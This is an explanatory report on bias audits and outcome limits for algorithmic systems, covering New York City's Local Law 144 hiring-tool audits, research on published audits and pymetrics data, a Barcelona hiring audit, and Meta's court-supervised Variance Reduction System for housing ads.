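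Researchers have handled the first problem better for an older certificate, ISO 9001, which covers quality management. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel matched certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, nearly 1,000 in total. They found that the certified companies later grew faster and were more likely to report no workplace injuries, but found no evidence that their injury costs changed. Matching can't remove every difference between companies that choose to get certified and those that don't.

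The EU's deadline could allow a stronger comparison because it will apply to companies whether or not they would have volunteered. Researchers would need to measure disparities in covered systems and in similar systems outside the Act well before December 2027. They would also have to account for providers that launch early to avoid the rules.

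## Mandatory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, more than four years before the EU's duties for such tools are due to apply. Employers must publish the results, but they may keep using a tool however bad its results are, as long as they break no other law. Researchers have since found that few employers publish audits and that the audits leave out a lot, but nobody has shown that the law reduced a disparity.

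### Which employers and tools the law covers

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation about job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer or employment agency may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. According to its guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law applies only to jobs at an office in the city at least part of the time and remote jobs attached to such an office. The law covers early screening as well as final decisions, but not software that searches for people who have not applied.

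The tool must also replace human judgment or "substantially" assist it, and the department defined this condition narrowly. As *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) explains, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that ranks applicants by a tool's score, their experience and their education therefore needs an audit if the score counts for 50% of the ranking, but not if all three count equally, even though the score can still decide who gets an interview.

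Two employers can therefore use the same model and have different duties. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts on the law between July and December 2023. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Some of the researchers had taken part in that dispute by commenting on the draft rules.

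The employer is responsible for the audit, although the vendor usually holds the model and much of the data. The city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had great difficulty getting data from both employers and vendors. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. It bars anyone who helped to build, sell or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor, from auditing it, but the interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

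### What an audit measures

If a tool advances or rejects people, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Asian women. The law does not require figures on age or disability, so an audit could miss the kind of age disparity that the plaintiffs allege in *Mobley v. Workday*. The auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

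If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone in the data. Gerchick and colleagues point out that employers rarely use the median as their threshold, so the scoring rate can hide a disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.33.

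The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the source of the data, the rates and ratios, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. Applicants can ask for a different way to apply, but according to Wright and colleagues, the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it.

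*The Rules of the City of New York* gives an example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 12 of 16 Hispanic men but only 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, so the Asian women's impact ratio is 0.33. The numbers are too small to prove much, but even with thousands of applicants, the employer could publish this ratio and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. An applicant might use the published figures in a discrimination claim, so complying with the audit law can increase an employer's risk under other laws.

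### How many employers publish an audit

In the law's first months, few employers appeared to be following it. Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may not have heard of the law, may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report where the students couldn't find it. An employer might also have completed an audit but kept it private to avoid a lawsuit. The researchers call this "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one, so the researchers could count the employers that complied but not those that violated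 the law.

An employer with a bad audit result has some reason not to disclose it, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the fines. The law sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant.

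If employers with bad results are less likely to publish, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Suppose 100 employers each commission an audit, and half of the tools have an impact ratio below 0.8. If 80% of the employers with good results publish them but only 20% of those with bad results do, 50 audits will be published, and 40 of them will have good results. The public would see a pass rate of 80% when the real one is 50%. This may partly explain why 96% of the impact ratios in the audits that the students found were above 0.8.

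The council expected publicity to put pressure on employers, partly because applicants could avoid biased tools. *New Research*, a summary by Consumer Reports, which worked on the study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits and notices. An applicant who did find an audit or notice would also need enough other job offers to turn an employer down.

### How the city enforces the law

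The city relies mainly on complaints to find violations, but its system for receiving them barely worked. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

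The department received very few real complaints and never investigated why. Broken phone routing may partly explain the low number, but applicants also can't complain about a tool they don't know about.

The department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. The department has not confirmed them, and one company may account for several. The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that listed employers with published audits, so the review could not measure how many employers needed an audit but did not publish one.

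In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond responding to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised, for example, to keep better records of complaints and consult the city's technology office more often. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified. The staff concluded that the department can investigate without waiting for a complaint but rarely does, whereas Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no such power.

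No fine under the law appears to be public. The Comptroller's staff found that enforcement actions of any kind had been rare, and Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), an August overview, mentions no penalty. Enforcement could still become stricter. The department got a new commissioner in January 2026, and Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a tougher approach. The mayor's first orders to the department, however, concerned hidden fees and subscriptions. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

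Illinois and Connecticut have since passed laws on AI in employment that do not require audits. Since January 2026, Illinois's civil rights law has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using postal codes as a substitute for group membership. The Illinois law is closer to an outcome requirement than New York's, though it sets no numerical limit. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, mostly requires notices to applicants and employees. Like California's rules, it lets courts consider whether an employer tested for bias.

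### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit that employers and vendors published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had published an audit. Gerchick works for the ACLU, which has campaigned for stricter audits, but the team has published its data and code so others can check the analysis.

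In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, even though 96% of all ratios were above 0.8. Both figures are possible because each audit contains many ratios. The city's sample table for a résumé screener has 23. If 4% of all ratios were low and spread at random, about 61% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio.

The 53% figure does not mean that half of the tools are biased. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, where some groups are very small. In the city's sample table, the tool advances 7 of 17 Native American women, and their ratio is 0.79. Advancing one more woman would have raised it to 0.90. The city does not require a test of whether a gap could be due to chance.

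Some audits showed little about how the tool treated real applicants. The city allows auditors to use test data when there is too little historical data, and sets no requirements for the test data. About 16% of the reports used it. In one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, which gives about the same results for all groups however biased the tool is. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

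Auditors can also pool historical data from several employers, even if those employers used the tool for different types of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, and usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report. But two employers can set very different thresholds for the same tool. If one interviews the top half of applicants and another the top 5%, their combined selection rates won't match those of either employer.

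Auditors differed even on simple calculations. An impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, so it should never exceed 1. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio did, usually because the auditor had used a different group for comparison.

Vendors sometimes presented this evidence as proof of fairness. One wrote that its audit ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, but the public version did not report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, including some for which most applicants' demographic details were missing. The researchers found no audit in which this firm had failed a tool.

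Improvement between yearly audits would be useful evidence that the law works, but the researchers could not make a proper comparison. Of the 25 reports they found for 2023, only 13 had a counterpart for 2024. Some of the newer reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, while others added recent data or replaced the old data. Without version numbers, outsiders could not tell whether a vendor had changed its tool. Employers often replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved the old report could no longer see it. Even a good series of audits would lack a baseline from before the law.

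### When applicants' race or sex is unknown

Many applicants do not report their race or sex. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than not. The city does not allow auditors to infer it from names or with software, which prevents one source of error but means the calculations cover only the people who answered.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could change a result. They assumed that everyone of unknown sex or race belonged to one group, and that the tool had either rejected all of these people or advanced them all. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s advanced, and x applicants are of unknown group, then

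lowest possible selection rate = s ÷ (n + x)

highest possible selection rate = (s + x) ÷ (n + x).

Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the published impact ratio for women is 0.9. That figure excludes another 20 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the actual ratio would depend on how many of them the tool advanced. If it rejected all 20, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 120, or 37.5%. Dividing that by the men's rate of 50% gives a ratio of 0.75, below four-fifths. If it advanced all 20, the women's rate would be 65 ÷ 120, or 54%, and the ratio would be 1.08.

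The range is much wider for small groups. If the tool advanced 5 of 10 Native American applicants and 20 applicants did not state their race, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 17% (5 ÷ 30) to 83% (25 ÷ 30). In the city's sample table for a résumé screener, Black applicants have a ratio of 0.84, but the table leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 are of unknown race, their ratio could be as low as 0.51 or as high as 1.27.

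The researchers acknowledge that these are extreme cases, because applicants who withhold their race are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they did, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The true mix probably differs from both assumptions, since people who expect discrimination may be more reluctant to state their race. The researchers recommend that auditors publish such ranges. Auditors could also report the selection rate of applicants who gave no demographic details, because the tool assessed them too.

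### How a tool can pass overall and fail job by job

Missing data would be a smaller problem if auditors compared people who applied for the same job. When they combine jobs, disparities in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose an employer uses a tool for two jobs, and 100 men and 100 women apply for each. If the tool selects 60 men and 40 women for the first job, and 40 men and 60 women for the second, the combined selection rate is 50% for both men and women.

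| Job (invented) | Men advanced | Women advanced | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (women) |
| Receptionist | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (men) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool's impact ratio is below four-fifths for each job but 1 for the two jobs combined, because it favors men as accountants and women as receptionists. Favoring women as receptionists does not help a woman who applies to be an accountant.

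Pooling can also dilute a disparity that always affects the same group. For example, a tool might screen applicants for ten jobs with equal numbers of applicants. In nine of them, it advances half of each group. In the tenth, it advances half of the White applicants and a quarter of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.5. Across all ten jobs, the ratio is 0.95.

Pooling results across jobs can also show a disparity that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose a tool advances 80% of both men and women for one job and 20% of both for another. If 150 men and 50 women apply for the first job, and 50 men and 150 women for the second, 65% of the men advance overall but only 35% of the women. The pooled ratio is 0.54, which could lead an employer to change a tool that advanced men and women at the same rate within each job.

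### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, could look for this in real decisions because the hiring-software company pymetrics gave them records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could not edit or veto their research.

Applicants to these positions played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model by comparing the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role with random profiles from its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. About 42% of applications did not receive a recommendation, and employers were unlikely to consider them further.

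Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. Its own researchers published an analysis of selection rates across all applications and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American rules. In a separate study that the company paid for, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

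Bommasani and colleagues also found no ratio below 0.8 when they combined all the applications. They then separately tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions would normally produce many false alarms, so they used a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged positions.

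| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share recommended overall (White applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Overall impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most-selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

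About one in ten positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, but these positions received more than a quarter of all applications from Black people. The last row adds up to the about 40,000 lost recommendations mentioned in the previous section. News coverage described the affected candidates as qualified, but the researchers had no measure of qualifications.

All of these applications predate enforcement of Local Law 144, so the results cannot show whether the law works. They do show that the vendor's own attempt to remove bias did not prevent adverse impact in many positions, possibly because applicants for a particular job differed from the people on whom the company had tested its model. The study also shows that pooling data across positions can hide adverse impact. The city's sample audit uses data from multiple employers, and Bommasani and colleagues note that it appears to merge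 them without separating positions. An auditor who had treated the pymetrics data the same way would have reported ratios of 0.9 or more for Black and Asian applicants.

About 60% of applicants in the study did not report their race, so the researchers think they underestimated the number of people affected. That seems right, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction if applicants who reported their race differ from those who didn't. The researchers used an American standard, though only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country and more than half gave none. They also could not judge how well the games predicted performance, so employers may have been able to justify some of the adverse impact. Other vendors' tools, such as résumé screeners, may behave differently.

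Testing each position separately leaves fewer applicants in each test, so chance has a larger effect on the results. If 30 men and 30 women apply for a job and a fair process gives each person a 50% chance, one group's selection rate will be less than 0.8 times the other's more than a third of the time. A city that required separate results for every position without a significance test would get many false alarms. If it required the test, it would miss real disparities in jobs with few applicants. A sensible compromise might be to report positions with many applicants separately and group the rest by occupation and employer.

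Even perfect audits of each position would miss a harm that builds up across employers. Because pymetrics stored people's game results and reused them for later applications, someone who scored badly could be rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. An impact ratio cannot measure this harm because the people rejected everywhere may come from every group.

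The same vendor's records could provide a better test of the law. If researchers obtained its data from after July 2023, when enforcement began, they could compare positions in New York City with similar ones elsewhere, before and after that date. This would show whether disparities fell faster where audits were required, but not how much other vendors had changed.

### An audit of a whole hiring process in Barcelona

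An audit of a tool alone can also miss disparities that arise when people use it. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined hiring through Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. For each vacancy, an analyst at the agency chooses keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, and picks a shortlist from the results to send to the employer. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

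Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men for full-time jobs, a ratio of 0.76. Women did slightly better than men for part-time jobs. The ratio was 0.79 for jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000 a year, and there was no significant gap for jobs paying less.

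People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but none appeared in the data. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by age and sex, and Barcelona Activa kept no record of which filters they used. Someone may also have removed older people when preparing the data. The agency could not see how the platform matched people to vacancies or whom it had left out.

The study cannot show whether the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates caused the gaps. Its data did not cover skills or experience, and 24% of records did not include the candidate's sex. If the men who registered for full-time work had more relevant experience, that could explain some of the gap.

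A yearly audit like New York's would have revealed a large early gap in this process, because such audits measure whom a tool advances rather than whom an employer finally hires. In 2017, the agency shortlisted about 18% of candidates, with a gap of about 6.5 percentage points between men and women. With roughly equal numbers of each, that implies a ratio of about 0.69 between their shortlisting rates. Galdón-Clavell, who heads a firm that audits AI systems, therefore goes too far in arguing that such an audit would have declared the process non-discriminatory. The greater obstacle to detecting the gap is that a New York employer with the same process might not need an audit at all, because a person reviews the profiles and chooses the shortlist.

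By 2022 the gap had shrunk to about 1.3 points, partly because the overall shortlisting rate had fallen to about 9%, but the implied ratio had also risen, to about 0.87. There is no record that the agency or the vendor did anything to cause this. If Barcelona had introduced compulsory audits in 2018, the same figures would have looked like strong evidence that the audits worked.

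## Court-supervised limits on disparity in Meta's housing advertisements

In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a lawsuit by the US Justice Department by agreeing to limit disparities in who saw housing ads on its platforms. For most of these ads, the mix of sexes and races among the people who saw them had to be close to the mix among those who could have seen them. New York's law, by contrast, sets no limit on the disparities that employers have to publish. The settlement is probably the clearest case of an outcome requirement applied to an AI system in use. Outside researchers who tested the result found that disparities had shrunk, but that each ad also reached fewer people for the same money.

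### From targeting to delivery

A landlord who advertises on Facebook first chooses who may see the ad, such as adults within 20 miles of a city, a step called targeting. Meta's software then selects which of those people see it, a step called delivery. Either step can exclude a group.

The first remedies dealt mainly with targeting. In March 2019 the company, then called Facebook, settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights organisation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Facebook stopped offering housing advertisers targeting options that described, or were closely related to, groups protected by the Fair Housing Act. It also modified Lookalike Audience, a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and renamed it Special Ad Audience.

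Facebook modified the tool as it had promised, but this did not remove the bias. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sapiezynski and colleagues audited both tools and found that demographic bias persisted despite the 2019 measures. A likely reason is that other data can reveal race or sex. If most of a landlord's tenants are White, people who share their interests and habits will tend to be White too, even if the tool never uses race.

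Ad delivery can be biased even when an advertiser targets everyone equally. Researchers demonstrated this by running pairs of ads with the same targeting and comparing who saw them. Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity could affect how it distributes ads to different groups.

In 2018, the federal housing department filed a complaint about both ad targeting and ad delivery. The Justice Department took the case to court on 21 June 2022 and presented a settlement the same day. *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* describes the case as the department's first on algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to build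 a system to correct their delivery.

The settlement did not set performance targets for that system. Meta and the department had until the end of 2022, later extended by a few days, to agree on them, or the settlement would lapse. In the meantime, Meta had to report to the department every month on the system's performance, so the targets probably reflect what Meta's engineers had shown they could achieve. Choosing a limit this way is practical, but it does not establish how much disparity is harmless to people looking for a home.

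### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the eligible audience with the actual audience for each ad. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who has seen this particular ad.

The comparison uses impressions, each of which is one display of an ad to one person. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience received in the past 30 days, so people who use Facebook a lot count for more. If an eligible audience consists of 100 men who each saw 200 ads and 100 women who each saw 300, the women's eligible ratio is 30,000 ÷ 50,000, or 0.6, although they are half of the audience.

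A group's delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of the ad in question. The system adds up the differences between the two ratios across groups and halves the total:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

This is unrelated to what statisticians call variance. Imana and colleagues give an example in which men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men receive 40% of an ad's impressions and women 60%. The variance is

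½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%.

Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles, but it does not store their race. It estimates race from surnames and postal areas, using census statistics, and assigns a person to a group if the estimated probability is above 50%. It then adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them. The calculation uses four categories: African American, Hispanic, White and other.

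To reduce the variance, the system changes the advertiser's bids. Whenever Meta can show someone an ad, its software holds an auction among the ads that target that person. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose a landlord's ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.10. Meta's software predicts that a man has a 3% chance of clicking and a woman a 2% chance. The ad's total value is 0.40 for the man and 0.30 for the woman. If the best competing ad has a value of 0.35, only the man sees the landlord's ad.

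If too few women have seen the ad, the system can multiply the bid by, for example, 1.3. The ad's value for the woman rises to 13 × 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.36, and she sees it. The system can also lower bids for people whose group has seen the ad too often. The software that chooses the adjustment receives a numerical summary of the person and the latest variance measurement, but not the person's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance. Meta repeats the measurement and adjusts the bids throughout the campaign.

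### The targets and the verified results

The settlement allows some ads to exceed the limits. A letter to the judge from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sets out targets for the percentage of housing ads with a variance at or below a given limit. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. By the end of the year, 91.7% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a variance of 10% or less by sex, and 81.0% had to meet the same limit by estimated race. Meta also had to meet targets for a stricter limit of 5%, and slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions.

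Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results every four months. For May to August 2024, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) confirmed that 95.1% of the larger ads were within 10% by sex and 85.5% were within 10% by estimated race. Earlier reports, starting with Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), show how coverage increased.

| Period (four of the first five) | Within 10% by sex | Target | Within 10% by estimated race | Target |
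|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 89.7% | 82.6% | 77.2% | 72.2% |
| May–August 2023 | 94.5% | 87.2% | 81.0% | 76.1% |
| September–December 2023 | 94.8% | 91.7% | 82.3% | 81.0% |
| May–August 2024 | 95.1% | 91.7% | 85.5% | 81.0% |

Meta met every target in these periods, including those for the 5% limit. Its results on race kept improving after the targets stopped rising. But the table has no data from before the system started, so it cannot show how much the system reduced disparities.

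A variance of 10% is also a larger disparity than it sounds. For two groups of equal size, it means that one receives two-thirds as many impressions as the other, well below the four-fifths threshold. For a small group, the limit is looser still. If 10% of an ad's eligible impressions belong to Black users and no Black user sees the ad, the variance is

½ × (|0.1 − 0| + |0.9 − 1|) = 0.1,

so the ad is still within the limit. The 5% limit is more protective, but in mid-2024 only 68.8% of the larger ads met it by estimated race.

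The initial penalty for missing a target was mild. Meta would only have had to explain the failure and say how it would fix it. If it failed in two consecutive periods, the two sides would have had to try to resolve the dispute themselves before asking the court to act. Meta still faced regular checks against numerical limits that a judge could enforce.

### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid it, and the Justice Department consented. Guidehouse received totals for each ad, broken down by group, and recalculated the variance and coverage. Its coverage figures matched Meta's every time. This rules out errors in the final arithmetic, but Guidehouse would have reproduced any mistake Meta made in counting impressions.

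Guidehouse could not see individual users' records, so it invented a set of users and ads and had Meta's software process them. In the first review, this test showed that the privacy noise made Meta's results look worse. At the 5% limit, coverage by estimated race was 54.2% without the noise but averaged 32.9% with it. With the noise, one ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on the same data.

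Measuring only a sample of each eligible audience, as Meta does, could have the opposite effect. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (October 2023) describes another test with invented data, in which coverage by estimated race at the 5% limit was 43.6% in Meta's samples but 39.2% in the full audience. Guidehouse accepted the sampling because Meta and the department had agreed to it and the samples were large enough by ordinary standards.

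The review also led Meta to discover that many samples from late 2023, when the margins on race were narrow, were smaller than they should have been. About a tenth contained less than three-quarters of the users Meta had requested, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024). Guidehouse had sampling data for only the last five weeks of the period, so it extrapolated from those and calculated that the shortfall could not have changed coverage enough to make Meta miss a target.

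Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information on costs. The settlement allowed it to request more data only if it needed the data to check the agreed targets. If Meta refused, Guidehouse could start a process that could end in court. Its task did not include checking whether advertisers paid more or whether fewer people saw their ads.

### Testing the system with pairs of ads

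Imana and colleagues investigated those questions as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad twice, and switched on the Variance Reduction System for one of the runs by declaring the ad to be about housing. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and the researchers expected Meta to deliver some of them unevenly. They could not use real housing ads, because Meta may reject those if the advertiser does not declare them.

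The researchers drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list sex and race. Each audience had equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers arranged the audiences to let them infer it from location. They ran 36 pairs, using six ads, two characteristics (sex and race) and three audiences for each. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

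The system reduced racial disparities. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, but with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Disparities by sex were smaller to begin with, and 15 of 18 pairs were already below 5% without the system.

Outsiders cannot see Meta's eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that used the system. This method makes those ads look close to the target. The raw figures do not have this problem, and they also show a large change. Black people made up 60–65% of those who saw the hair ad without the system and 43–44% with it. Because the researchers ran both versions themselves, their results are much stronger evidence of an effect than Guidehouse's figures.

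With the system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. Meta does not tell advertisers how the system changes their bids or costs. One possible explanation is that the system bids more for people who are expensive to reach and passes up some who are cheap.

These averages come from small, one-day campaigns in one state, and the system took a few hours to start working. The two ads in each pair ran on separate audiences to keep them from competing with each other, so they may have faced different competing advertisers. A month-long campaign for a large housing development might have a different result.

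### Housing ads compared with job and credit ads

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads in the United States in October 2023. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), then Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote that the industry had not settled on an approach to fairness in advertising, but that Meta could not wait for consensus. The post presents the system as a way to distribute ads more equitably while protecting users' privacy, and cites the reviewer's findings that Meta had met the agreed standards.

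Imana and colleagues tested the voluntary extension to job and credit ads by declaring the same hair ad as one or the other. Its audience was then 55–60% Black, much closer to the 60–65% without the system than to the 43–44% when the ad was declared as housing. The variance stayed above 10%.

Meta had said publicly that it used the same system for all three categories, but only housing ads had binding targets. The comparison suggests that the targets made a difference, since the company, the technology and the ad were the same. However, the comparison covers only one ad with three audiences, and Meta may have had technical reasons for different settings. Meta has not published targets for the other categories, so outsiders cannot tell whether it regards these results as a failure.

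### How an ad can meet the limit without helping anyone

The settlement measures how evenly Meta distributes impressions, including repeat impressions to the same person. Suppose men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, and Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. The variance is zero, although 100 men and only one woman saw the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend instead measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

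Meta can also reduce the variance by levelling down, which means making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. For example, if 600 men and 400 women each see an ad once, Meta could bring the variance to zero by showing it to 200 fewer men and no additional women. This happened to some extent in the experiment. In four of the six pairs for the hair ad, both groups saw less of the ad when the system was on. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers without a corresponding gain in the other.

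The limit applies to overrepresentation as well as underrepresentation. Meta's usual delivery of the hair ad favoured Black people and women, so the system reduced the number of them who saw it. It would presumably do the same with a housing ad that Black users were seeing more often than their eligible ratio. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the goal is to treat every group equally or to improve access for groups that have historically had less. The settlement's formula implements only equal treatment.

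Another gap is that an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards coverage as one with a million. The race target lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit, and Meta could choose the largest ones. To see how much this might matter, Imana and colleagues analysed political ads, because Meta publishes data on them. Their sample had about 33,000 ads with 1.3 billion impressions, and the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of the impressions. If housing ads have a similar distribution, Meta could meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected.

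The researchers present this as a possibility and have no evidence that Meta did it. Guidehouse's figures give a weak reason to doubt it, because coverage was slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300. But those figures are poor evidence about ads with a million impressions. Guidehouse received the number of impressions for each ad, so it could have checked whether the largest ads were more likely to exceed the limit.

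The system also measures only sex and estimated race, although the government alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin as well. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide based on the same research, adds that the system does not cover combinations of characteristics. Suppose an eligible audience is a quarter White men, a quarter White women, a quarter Black men and a quarter Black women. If Meta shows an ad only to White women and Black men, in equal numbers, the variance is zero by both sex and race, even though no Black woman has seen the ad.

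### Dividing the budget between groups

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler way to reach a balanced audience. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 such comparisons, the four campaigns together reached more Black users, more White users, more women and more men.

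The result shows that an audience can be fairer without being smaller. Splitting the budget would also let advertisers see exactly how much they were spending on each group. The researchers do not offer it as a finished solution, because equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions. If one group is more expensive to reach, $5 will buy fewer impressions. Dividing a budget also becomes awkward as more characteristics are added, since two sexes, four racial categories and five age bands make 40 campaigns.

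Most advertisers do not know their audience's race, and Meta does not let housing advertisers target by sex, so Meta would have to divide the budget for them. It could use the same estimates of race that it uses now, but it would have to assign individual users to a racial group before showing them an ad. Under the settlement, it proposed to use these estimates only for aggregate measurements. The present system uses race less directly in each decision about showing an ad, but is much harder for advertisers to understand.

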